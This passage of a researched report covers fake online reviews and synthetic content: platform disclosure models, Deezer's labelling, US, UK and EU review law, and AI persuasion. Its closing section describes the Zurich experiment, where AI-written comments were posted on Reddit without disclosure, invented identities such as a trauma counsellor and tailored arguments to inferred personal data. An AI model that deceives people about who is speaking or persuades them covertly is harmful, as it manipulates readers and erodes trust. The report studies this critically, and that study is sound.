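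Trustpilot could tell these explanations apart using information it already has. If it ran its 2025 filter on the reviews it received in 2023 and also flagged 11% of them, the increase would come from the filter, not from growing fraud. Investigators could then check a random sample of the removed reviews for mistakes and a sample of the published ones for fakes, using account records and proof of purchase instead of the wording.

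Outsiders can repeat their tests with planted fakes. Google once told Which? that its systems scan every review before publication. *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* reports that Which? later listed another invented business on Google and that its fake reviews appeared there again. Reviews that Which? bought for Trustpilot appeared more slowly. Unlike the number of removals, the same test run every year would show whether buying a fake review is becoming harder.

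## 2025 to 2026: how strictly a platform should police synthetic content that sells

A platform that can recognise machine-made content still has to decide whether to label it, demote it or leave it alone. Since 2025, economists have modelled this choice for platforms that earn money from such content. They recommend quite different policies, mainly because they make different assumptions about the harm synthetic content does.

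### What a label costs

Suppose that an AI-made video earns 100 without a label and 80 with one, and that the platform keeps 30%. Labelling cuts the platform's revenue from the video from 30 to 24. The platform will label willingly only if each unlabelled AI video reduces its other revenue by more than 6 through lost trust, for example because viewers who feel deceived watch less of everything else.

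If half of the lost revenue moves to other videos on the platform, labelling costs the platform only 3. The cost also depends on the audience, since the label penalty was large for restaurant reviews but negligible in one study of short stories.

Creators have more to lose than the platform. In the example, a label cuts the creator's share from 70 to 56. If the platform requires creators to disclose AI use and its detector catches 60% of those who don't, a creator who hides it earns 61.6 on average instead of 56. A fine of about 9.3 for each video caught would remove the advantage.

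### Why enforcement can fade as AI improves

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled this problem in more detail. Each creator makes one item, either by hand or with AI, and revenue is proportional to the quality that viewers perceive. The model uses these quantities:

- An item made by hand has a quality of 1 and costs *c* to make. An AI item has a quality of *v* and costs only *δc*, where *δ* is less than 1.
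- The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue, and its detector classifies an item correctly with probability *β*.
- Viewers value a labelled AI item at *fv*. Some audiences mind AI more than others, so *f* varies between creators and is spread evenly from 0 to 1.
- If the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers multiply the item's value by a further discount *k*, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*.

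A creator therefore earns, after costs,

(1 − *r*) − *c* by working by hand,

(1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc* by using AI and disclosing it, and

(1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* by using AI and hiding it.

The platform takes a share of revenue but gets none of the creator's savings. A creator may therefore switch to AI even though viewers like the result less, because the lower cost makes up for the lost revenue. The platform only loses. How strong this temptation is depends on

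*s* = *c*(1 − *δ*) / (1 − *r*),

which is the saving from AI as a share of what the creator receives for an item made by hand.

Wu and colleagues' diagrams use *c* = 0.5, *r* = 0.3, *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8. If AI also halves the cost of production, *s* is about 0.36, and their formulas give the following results for a platform that requires disclosure.

| Quality of AI items (*v*) | Most profitable penalty (*p*) | What creators do |
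|---|---:|---|
| Below 0.64 | None needed | All work by hand |
| 0.64 to 0.84 | None needed | Work by hand or disclose AI |
| 0.84 to 1.30 | Rises from 0 to 0.31 | Work by hand or disclose AI |
| 1.30 to 1.88 | 0.31 | Work by hand, hide AI or disclose it |
| Above 1.88 | 0 | Hide AI or disclose it |

At first the platform deters all hiding. It does so as long as

(1 − *β*)*v* + *βk* < 1.

The left side is the average value of a hidden AI item that, if labelled, viewers would value as much as a handmade one. Hiding reduces the platform's revenue while that average is below 1. With these numbers, the average reaches 1 when AI items are 30% better than handmade ones.

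Beyond that point the platform lets some creators hide AI use. The penalty still discourages people from switching to AI just to save money, but it also pushes others into disclosing good AI items, which viewers then discount. Balancing the two effects gives a penalty of

*p* = *s*(1 − *βk*) / *β*,

or about 0.31, which does not depend on the quality of AI. The penalty needed to deter all hiding does keep growing, and at *v* = 1.5 it would be 0.44. In this example, enforcement becomes partial because the platform leaves the penalty unchanged while the temptation to hide AI increases.

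Once AI quality reaches 1.88, the penalty keeps only about 8% of creators working by hand. The platform then gains less from their work than it loses when other creators disclose, so it removes the penalty.

### When the platform wants a disclosure rule at all

The platform could also label the AI items its detector finds instead of requiring disclosure. Wu and colleagues conclude that requiring disclosure is more profitable only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both intermediate.

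Their profit formulas show why. As long as some creators still work by hand, AI changes the platform's revenue, compared with a site that has no AI content, by the fraction

[(1 − *v*)² − *s*²] / (2*βv*)

if there is no disclosure rule. A rule that deters all hiding multiplies this change by *β*, which is less than 1, so it shrinks losses and gains alike. The rule therefore pays when AI is reducing the platform's revenue, which happens when *v* is within *s* of 1. If AI items are exactly as good as those made by hand, the platform's revenue is 11% lower without the rule and 6% lower with it.

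In the example, the disclosure rule stops raising the platform's earnings when AI quality reaches about 1.36. The platform stops deterring all hiding at 1.30, so if it can drop the rule, it deters only some hiding in the short range between 1.30 and about 1.36. A better detector also stops being useful at about 1.36. Beyond that, a platform without a disclosure rule earns less as its detector improves, because it labels more items that viewers would otherwise have enjoyed at full value.

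Creators as a group always earn less under the disclosure rule. The rule discourages AI use regardless of the quality of AI items, so it raises the average quality of content only if AI items are worse than those made by hand.

The model assumes that viewers punish only creators whose hidden AI use the platform catches, and never become suspicious of other items. In the Amazon simulations, however, mistrust of the whole site cost the platform more than fake reviews earned it. If hidden AI use has a similar effect, giving up enforcement is less profitable than the model implies.

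The second assumption, that every wrongly flagged creator appeals successfully at no cost, has the opposite effect. At *β* = 0.6, the detector wrongly flags 40% of the items people make by hand. If appeals take time and sometimes fail, enforcement drives away creators the platform wants to keep.

### What viewers infer from a missing label

*Designing detection algorithms for AI-generated content* (Chen, Ke and Shin, 2025) considers how accurate a platform's detector should be. According to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026), Chen, Ke and Shin show that the most accurate detector is not necessarily best for the platform. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for very good AI, but they assume that viewers take every unlabelled item at face value. Chen, Ke and Shin's subtitle lists "consumer inference" first, which suggests that their result depends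 partly on what people conclude from a label or its absence.

Suppose half of all items are AI-made and the detector never flags human work. If it catches 60% of the AI items, 29% of the unlabelled items are still AI-made, compared with 9% if it catches 90%. Viewers who know this will trust unlabelled items more when the detector is better, which helps honest creators. That trust also makes evading the detector more valuable, so creators may put more effort into it.

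### Paying for scarce content without a detector

Chaimanowong assumes that the platform cannot detect AI, that an AI item is as good as a human one on the same subject, and that making it costs nothing. The harm comes from the mix of content. People who work by hand make what they themselves like, and their tastes match the audience's, but people who use AI get a random draw from whatever the generator tends to produce. As a result, some genres get too much content and others too little.

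If *p* is the share of the audience interested in a genre and *q* the amount of content in it, the genre's revenue is

*p*^*α* *q*^(1 − *α*),

where *α* is between 0 and 1. Each additional item in a genre therefore adds less than the one before. Suppose the audience is split equally between two genres and *α* is 0.5. If the content is split equally too, revenue is 1. If AI users push the split to 90:10, revenue falls to about 0.89, and each item in the neglected genre earns three times as much as one in the crowded genre.

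Chaimanowong finds that the platform can raise its profit by sharing revenue with creators of high-value content. The payment depends on what the item is, not on how it was made, so no one has to identify human work. Creators whose own tastes lie in a well-paid genre are sure to be paid if they work by hand. If they use AI, they are paid only when the generator happens to produce something in that genre, so the payment encourages them to work by hand.

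A bonus for scarce content depends on AI users having little control over what they produce. If a creator can ask a generator for the kind of song that is scarce, the bonus will attract AI songs too. On a review site, paying extra for reviews of restaurants that have few would encourage people to invent visits. The scheme therefore suits entertainment better than reports of experience.

### Why a moderator might check less than it could

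*Moderating Content-Hosting Platforms* (Ng and Taylor, 2025) studies messages that can be false. For example, an influencer learns whether a product is good but wants people to buy it either way. She can put effort into her video that viewers can see and enjoy. The platform checks a share *I* of all messages and deletes those it finds to be false.

Effort makes a message credible because a liar risks wasting it. If persuading viewers is worth *g* to the influencer, an honest one has to put in effort of at least

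*e* = *g*(1 − *I*),

since a liar would gain nothing by matching it. If the platform checks nothing, honest influencers have to spend everything they could gain, so nobody joins. The more the platform checks, the less effort they need.

Suppose *g* is 10, 40% of products are good, and joining the platform costs 1. Influencers join only if the platform checks more than 25% of messages. If it checks half, an honest recommendation takes an effort of 5. If it checks 90%, the effort falls to 1, and the videos become dull. Once enough people have joined, a platform that sells viewers' attention may therefore prefer to check less, even if checking is free.

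AI changes this balance because it makes effort easier to fake. Suppose AI halves the cost of effort, only liars use it, and viewers recognise and ignore 40% of AI messages. If the platform checks half of all messages, honest influencers now need an effort of 6 instead of 5. To bring that back to 5, the platform has to check 58% of messages. Ng and Taylor conclude that a moderator acting in the public interest would respond to AI-generated falsehoods by checking more messages.

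Wu and colleagues recommend the opposite for very good AI. In their model, AI content entertains people and doesn't lead anyone to make a bad decision. In Ng and Taylor's model, the message can be false, and more convincing production makes the lie more harmful. Songs and stories are closer to the first model and fake reviews are closer to the second, so a platform that hosts both could reasonably relax its policy on songs and stories while tightening it on reviews.

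However, Ng and Taylor's argument for limited checking is weaker for reviews, because most customers do not write at length to prove their honesty, and a language model can now write a long review at almost no cost.

### Platforms that write reviews themselves

Some platforms also produce synthetic text. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, tested whether such text could help a site recommend hotels. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write replacements for TripAdvisor reviews. In one version, the model improved the customer's draft. In another, it was given only the customer's ratings for things like service and cleanliness, plus basic facts about the hotel and the stay.

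They then trained a recommender to predict how many stars a customer would give a hotel. The table shows the root-mean-square error of its predictions, a measure of typical error that weights large mistakes more heavily.

| Review text used for training | Error in stars |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.154 |
| Written by AI from ratings and hotel data | 1.052 |
| Written by customers, improved by AI | 1.029 |
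| Written by customers | 1.014 |

AI-written reviews therefore gave almost three-quarters of the improvement that real ones did. But the recommender without reviews had data only on which customer had rated which hotel, whereas the AI-written reviews also contained the detailed ratings and the hotel's class. The gain may come from those facts, which the platform could have given the recommender directly. The AI-written reviews did not significantly improve the ranking of recommended hotels.

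Training a recommender on human-written reviews produced a lower error than training it on AI-written ones, even when it was tested on AI-written reviews (1.011 versus 1.052). A platform therefore has a reason to know which reviews people wrote, even if its readers don't care.

The platform can train on these invented reviews without showing them to anyone. Ziv and colleagues also suggest offering AI drafts that customers who are reluctant to write could edit and post. This would increase the number of reviews, but some customers might approve a sentence about breakfast that they would never have written themselves.

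### Summaries that favour fake reviews

Amazon has placed AI-generated summaries above its customer reviews since August 2023. The system finds themes that many reviews mention, classifies opinions about each as positive or negative, and writes a short paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the chosen themes have little influence on the summary.

In a preliminary draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that this method favours fake reviews. Paid reviewers tend to praise general merits, so their reviews resemble each other, while honest customers mention more unusual details. Zhai and Ching found that each review earlier researchers had classified as fake mentioned an average of 0.40 of the themes in Amazon's summaries, compared with 0.26 for genuine five-star reviews.

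Part of this gap exists because the fakes were longer, averaging 58 words against 43 for the genuine five-star reviews. If mentions rise in proportion to length, genuine reviews as long as the fakes would mention 0.34 themes on average, so length would account for about 60% of the difference. The fakes still have more influence on the summary, but Amazon could remove much of that advantage by giving long reviews less weight.

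Zhai and Ching also compared the 2025 summaries for thousands of products. They identified suspicious products by their low grades on RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews. Among products with the same average rating, the suspicious ones had slightly more positive summaries. The difference in the themes' tone was about what an extra 0.06 stars would produce.

In a separate comparison, products from outside sellers had more positive summaries than those Amazon sold itself. The difference disappeared among products over $100, as we would expect if fake reviews caused it, since refunding a reviewer costs more when the product is expensive.

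After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales-rank numbers of suspicious products fell by about 20% relative to those of other products, meaning that the suspicious products sold better. This is weaker evidence that the summaries helped them, because RateBud's grades depend partly on how quickly reviews arrive, and Zhai and Ching applied the grades to products they found in 2025. A product that had become popular since 2023 for other reasons might have received a burst of reviews and therefore a lower grade.

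If the effect is real, the summaries make each fake review more valuable to the seller. They could also raise Amazon's commission in the short run, since fakes raised commission in the simulations of its market as long as trust did not fall further.

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, modelled a platform that owns a generator, needs creators' permission to use their work in it, and pays those who agree a share of the generator's revenue. Such a platform cannot simply let AI content displace human creators, because its generator depends on their work.

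### What Deezer does

The French music-streaming service Deezer labels tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and leaves them available, but excludes them from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer (2026) says it does this to protect artists' promotion and income. It flagged more than 13.4 million such tracks in 2025.

By October 2026, Deezer had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3% of streams. The company also announced a switch, due before the end of the year, that will let listeners remove AI music from their search results. Deezer loses no business from listeners who leave the switch off, whereas a ban would also take the music away from people who like it.

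AI music could have a small share of streams even if listeners liked it, because Deezer never recommends it and most newly uploaded songs attract few listeners whoever made them. But up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent and did not come from listeners. If that rate still held, people playing AI music would account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of Deezer's total streams.

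In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Deezer's head of research described the company's real opponents as people who use scripts to generate thousands of songs and upload them in batches. In July, Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Under these rules, an AI song with real listeners can stay if it isn't linked to fraud.

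Being strict probably costs Deezer little. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever songs she plays, so labeling a song as synthetic has no direct cost like the 6 in the opening example. Labeling costs Deezer money only if she cancels because she can't find music she likes.

Strictness also helps Deezer sell its service. It licenses its detector to other companies and offers a free tool that finds AI tracks in playlists on any streaming service. The tool appears next to an invitation for users to move their music libraries to Deezer, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry*. None of the models above includes this kind of income.

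In Deezer's own survey with the polling firm Ipsos, 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries said they want labels on AI music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Although 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, Deezer's data showed that 57% of people did. Some listeners are evidently choosing songs they would want labeled.

### YouTube and other platforms

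YouTube depends more directly on what people watch, because it shares the revenue from videos with their creators. Since 2024 it has required creators to disclose altered or synthetic content. In July 2025 it announced stricter rules against "inauthentic" videos. Ng and Taylor attribute these rules to the growing volume of AI-generated material, and news coverage at the time described them as a crackdown on mass-produced and repetitive videos. Like Deezer's deletion rules, they target bulk production and leave room for popular AI content.

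Meta introduced labels such as "Imagined with AI" on Facebook and Instagram in 2024, while X, Reddit and Bluesky had no general requirement to disclose AI use when Wu and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Scott's later news brief, *The label is coming for your product*, described Snapchat and LinkedIn as moving towards labelling AI content and showing it to fewer people.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, pointed out that Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta also develop AI generators, and that OpenAI became both a developer and a platform in 2025. A label that puts viewers off can reduce both a company's advertising revenue and demand for its generator. These companies have more to lose from a strict policy than Deezer does, so Deezer's policy is weak evidence of what they would choose.

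## 2024 to 2026: laws that change what platforms and sellers stand to lose

A platform that sets its own policy on fake reviews weighs the revenue they bring in against the trust it loses by hosting them, while a seller weighs the price of a fake review against the extra sales. Fines can change these calculations, but only for whoever has to pay them. The United States has aimed its penalties mainly at sellers, and Britain has also put duties on platforms.

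### What a fine does to a seller's profit

If a seller faces a fine of *F* for a fake review, and the chance of receiving it is *q*, the expected penalty is

*qF*.

The maximum US civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). That figure dates from January 2025. The White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to skip the usual increase for 2026 because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

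In the simulations of Amazon's market, a typical fake review cost the seller $11.70 and brought in $55.15 of extra profit within four weeks, a gain of about $43. If one fake review in 10,000 led to the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $5.31 per review, and faking would still be profitable. It would stop being profitable if more than about one in 1,200 led to that fine.

The seller's gain and the maximum fine both grow in proportion to the number of fakes, so the break-even chance of a fine stays the same as long as the seller can pay. A seller with 1,000 such fakes gains about $43,000 and risks a fine of $53 million. But if the business is worth $500,000, the owner can lose no more than that, so the chance of a fine must exceed about 9% to deter the owner. Actual fines may also be far below the maximum, which National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties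 for Rule Violations* (2026) describes as a ceiling on what the government can seek in court.

### The American rule and the sites it leaves alone

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, spent almost two years preparing its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024. The rule bans buying or selling fake reviews and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, so it covers the refund deals on Facebook. It also bans undisclosed reviews by certain company insiders, review sites that a company controls but presents as independent, some ways of suppressing bad reviews, and the sale of fake followers. The FTC dropped a proposed ban on reusing one product's reviews to sell a substantially different product.

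The main change was the threat of fines. According to Gordon, Munoz and McKennie, the FTC could previously obtain only court orders against fake reviews, and needed state attorneys general to join a case to obtain money. The exception was settlements, such as the fashion retailer Fashion Nova's agreement to pay $4.2 million over claims that it blocked negative reviews, FTC records show. Under the new rule, courts can impose civil penalties, but only for knowing violations, according to FTC staff guidance.

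The FTC's rule largely exempts sites that merely host reviews. Kelley Drye's *FTC Staff Issues FAQs on the “Fake Review” Rule* reports the staff's view that a business is not liable for hosting fakes it did not write or buy, and need not investigate whether the reviews on its site are genuine. This changes if the business offers a reward for reviews. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, warns that reviews a business pays for count as its own advertising, so they must be truthful and disclose the payment.

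Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act probably protects platforms as well, because it stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. According to Gordon and colleagues, the campaign group Fake Review Watch accepted this at the FTC's hearing on the rule but argued that the agency might still be able to make platforms more transparent.

US law does put some duties on marketplaces. The INFORM Consumers Act requires them to help shoppers avoid and report stolen, counterfeit or unsafe goods, and FTC records show that Temu agreed in 2025 to pay $2 million over alleged breaches. In September 2026 the FTC also asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonation scams should address the platforms that promote them (FTC, 2026), but neither measure requires platforms to look for fake reviews.

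### Enforcement so far

The FTC took its first public step under the rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to describe how they would comply.

In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees posing as customers wrote several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that the company gave free products and discounts for five-star reviews. *There Should Be a Price to Pay for Knowingly Lying to Consumers*, an article by the advertising watchdog TINA.org, adds that AI chatbots wrote some of the reviews, though the violation would be the same if people had written them all.

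TruHeight and its owners settled with the FTC for $4 million, but the final order suspends the rest once they have paid $750,000, because they could not afford the full amount. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, $750,000 is $250 each, compared with a theoretical maximum of $53,000 each, or $159 million in total. Part of the payment was for unsupported health claims, so the amount paid per fake review was even lower. At $250 per fake, the FTC would have to catch more than one in six to cancel out a gain of $43 on each.

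The following month, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a company that allegedly invented local repair firms. It created more than 15,000 fake profiles on Google, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*. The FTC said the company used made-up five-star reviews to dilute the one-star reviews from real customers. Forty fake five-star reviews would raise a profile with ten one-star reviews from 1.0 stars to 4.2. The government is seeking civil penalties from the company and its owner, but not from Google, which hosted the profiles.

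In the largest case, the fashion retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations that included favouring positive reviews on its site and suppressing or deleting genuine critical ones. *Shein to Pay $100 Million to Settle US FTC Claims* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the FTC had accused Shein of violating the reviews rule, among other laws, and that the settlement still needed a judge's approval. Shein did not admit liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The payment also covers complaints about late deliveries, poor customer service and the origin of cotton, so the $100 million cannot be attributed to suppressed reviews alone.

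An American site can therefore get into trouble for deleting honest complaints, but rarely for leaving up fakes that strangers post.

### The Rytr case

The FTC also tried to hold a toolmaker responsible. Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, offered a feature that generated unlimited customer reviews. The agency argued in 2024 that the feature was likely useful only for helping people post fakes. That December it banned Rytr from selling any review-writing service for 20 years, Inside Privacy reported.

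Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson pointed out that an honest customer could use the tool to draft a review from a few keywords, and Holyoak said that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a fake review written by Rytr, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*.

Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC's *Rytr Order* reopened the case and set the ban aside. The FTC said that the alleged facts did not show a violation and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation. About half an hour later, it announced its ten warning letters, as the law firm Reed Smith noted. A business that posts fake reviews still breaks the rule, whichever tool it uses.

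The ban would probably have had little effect on the number of fake reviews. Any general chatbot can write one, and on Amazon the text is a tiny part of what a verified fake costs.

### Britain puts duties on platforms

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 treats fake reviews as always unfair, so the regulator does not have to prove that a particular fake misled anyone. The Act also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, so a platform does not break the law merely because a fake appears on its site.

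Under the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, fine it and order it to compensate customers, according to SCL's *Amazon gives undertakings to CMA regarding fake online reviews* (2025). Previously it had to go to court. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the powers took effect on 6 April 2025 and allow fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover.

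Even a small chance of a fine on that scale could outweigh a platform's gain from fake reviews. In the Amazon simulations, quietly removing the fakes reduced commission by 0.8%. Suppose a platform earns all its revenue from commissions, 5% of it in Britain. Leaving fakes up in Britain would then be worth 0.04% of its global revenue each year, and a 0.4% annual chance of the maximum fine would cancel that gain. The gain across a whole site is probably smaller than in the simulated markets.

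The CMA has also obtained formal undertakings from the two largest hosts of reviews. In January 2025, Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses it catches using fake reviews. In June 2025, Amazon promised to improve its detection and to impose tough sanctions on sellers and reviewers, according to the CMA's *Online reviews*. Amazon must also act against "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches a successful product's reviews to a different one. The FTC dropped this practice from its rule.

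Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority accepts Amazon’s commitments to tackle fake reviews* describes performance targets, time limits for investigating reports, and measures that make suspicious reviews less visible or give them less weight. The time limits could matter a great deal, because a fake review can earn back what the seller paid for it within a week. Giving a review less weight during an investigation would also reduce the seller's gain without permanently silencing an honest customer.

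The CMA had opened the Amazon case under the old law in June 2021. It took four years to obtain these promises, which involved no fine. It has since turned to other companies, checking review platforms across the market in 2025 and opening several investigations into some of the largest companies by October 2026, according to Osborne.

### The European Union requires an explanation

Since May 2022, EU rules have banned traders from posting or commissioning false reviews. A site that says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check this. Any trader that displays reviews must also tell readers whether and how it makes sure that reviewers bought or used the product.

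A site can satisfy this last duty by admitting that it checks nothing. The admission helps careful readers, but it reduces the number of fakes only if shoppers move to sites with better checks. The experiments on shoppers suggest that many would not notice the difference.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms in general to provide a way to report illegal content, and to give users reasons and a chance to appeal when removing their posts. The Act bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post.

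| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on reviews apply from | October 2024 | April 2025 | May 2022 |
| A seller buys fakes | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| A platform hosts strangers' fakes | Generally not liable | Must take reasonable steps against them | Must say whether and how it checks reviews |
| Maximum fine | $53,088 per knowing violation | 10% of global turnover | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in joint cross-border cases |

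### Labelling laws address who wrote the words

The EU and China also have laws on labelling AI content. These laws concern the origin of a text, image or recording, not whether it is deceptive.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output so that software can detect it. Businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose them. Businesses must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, though EU lawmakers considered giving providers of generators already on the market extra months to add the marks.

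A restaurant review would rarely count as a matter of public interest, and the disclosure duties do not cover people using AI privately. A diner who asks a chatbot to tidy up her review therefore doesn't have to disclose that. The duties also don't apply to an owner who writes fake reviews by hand, though he still breaks the ban on fake reviews.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further by placing duties on platforms too. AI generation services must add visible labels to many kinds of content and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell readers when they find it. If the label is missing but other signs point to AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI output.

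Hidden labels could help a music or video site, which receives whole files. They are less useful for reviews, because someone who pastes a chatbot's text into a review form doesn't copy the file's data with it. Even a label that survived would not show whether the customer was real.

### Should platforms be liable for fakes?

The main argument for holding platforms liable is that they have little reason to remove fake reviews on their own. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, though the bureau has made no finding. In the simulations, Amazon loses commission if it removes fake reviews and nobody notices.

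Platforms are also easier for regulators to reach than sellers. Many of the sellers and agents in the fake-review trade work abroad, where a fine from the FTC may be hard to collect. Amazon has offices and assets in the countries that might fine it, holds the account records that investigators need, and can act within days.

Against this, a platform that pays for every fake it misses has a reason to delete too much. Let *x* be the chance that a review is fake, *L* the expected penalty for leaving a fake up, and *h* what the platform loses by deleting a genuine review. Deleting is cheaper when

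*x* > *h* / (*h* + *L*).

If *h* and *L* are both $1, the platform deletes reviews that are more likely fake than not. If *L* rises to $9, it deletes any review with more than a 10% chance of being fake, even though up to nine in ten of the reviews near that threshold are genuine. The platform also loses less from a wrong deletion than the customer and the business do.

Travers Smith's *Fake reviews* warns that if a site recommending tradespeople penalises a business, the business may claim the decision was wrong and caused it significant harm. This gives platforms a reason to be careful mainly about removing favourable reviews, because a business is unlikely to complain when a site deletes an honest one-star review of it. Customers therefore need a right of appeal too.

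A duty to take reasonable steps, as in Britain, puts less pressure on platforms to delete reviews than a fine for each missed fake. But a platform could appear to comply by buying detection software and publishing a long report while leaving most of the profitable fakes in place. A regulator that looks only at procedures might reward this approach, which was also the most profitable policy for Amazon in the economists' analysis.

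Performance targets help only if they measure how well a platform separates fake reviews from genuine ones. A platform can meet a target for removals by deleting genuine reviews, and a deadline for investigations by rejecting complaints quickly. A regulator could instead plant fakes and check random samples of deleted and published reviews. With such tests, the British approach seems better than strict liability, because a platform would have to reduce fakes without deleting genuine reviews.

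Compliance costs are harder to judge. During the FTC's rulemaking, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, disputed that they would be minimal. The FTC reported that the bureau's two surveys drew only 18 and 19 responses, and that the hearing officer could not determine whether the costs would be minimal. The rule does not require platforms to search for fake reviews, a duty that would cost more and burden small sites most.

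### No measured fall in faking

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced the number of fake reviews. The announcements of the American and British cases describe payments and promises, but not changes in how many reviews sellers fake. Most of the research on Amazon predates the laws, and the Trustpilot data on new AI models end in 2024, only weeks after the American rule took effect. Osborne still found an active trade in October 2026, but it might have been larger without the laws.

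Amazon's British undertakings apply only to its UK store, so researchers could measure their effect by comparing how ratings and recruitment changed in Britain and Germany after June 2025 for products that the same sellers offer in both countries. If Amazon improved its filter everywhere at once, the comparison would understate the effect.

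## 2025 to 2026: what fake reviews do and do not tell us about AI persuasion at scale

Fake reviews are meant to change what people buy. Language models can also produce public posts and private conversations meant to change what people think about a war, a tax or a candidate. Experiments since 2025 show that the models can shift the views of people who are paying attention. It is much less clear how often this happens outside experiments, or whether platforms would stop it.

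### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there and counted the deltas. They summarised the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

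The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. The third used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the program wrote 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. After a researcher checked the winner for harmful content, an account posted it, usually within about 15 minutes.

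| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI fine-tuned on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

These rates probably overstate the AI's advantage. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped posts that later disappeared. If none of the comments on the dropped posts had won a delta, the 18% would fall to about 8%. The human figure also includes hasty replies, whereas the AI posted only the best of 16 attempts. Even so, the AI with personal details had a higher success rate than 99% of users who posted at least 30 comments.

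*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) objects that the study had no controls for bots or trolls, so some of the accounts counted as persuaded may have been bots. Also, a delta shows only that someone acknowledged a good argument. Nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later.

Part of the success may have come from lies about who was speaking. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive, released by moderators, of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. In 43% of the comments, the program claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Like fake reviews, these comments described experiences that nobody had. The three methods did not vary these claims, so the results cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the invented identities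 and experiences.

### What Reddit caught, and the dispute that followed

Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) that the researchers disclosed, according to Alpert and Adams. Because the researchers supplied the list, this is a rare measurement of recall on a live site. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the order of events is unclear and Reddit may have removed accounts after people had read their comments. It also doesn't show how many honest accounts the same filter removed.

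The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

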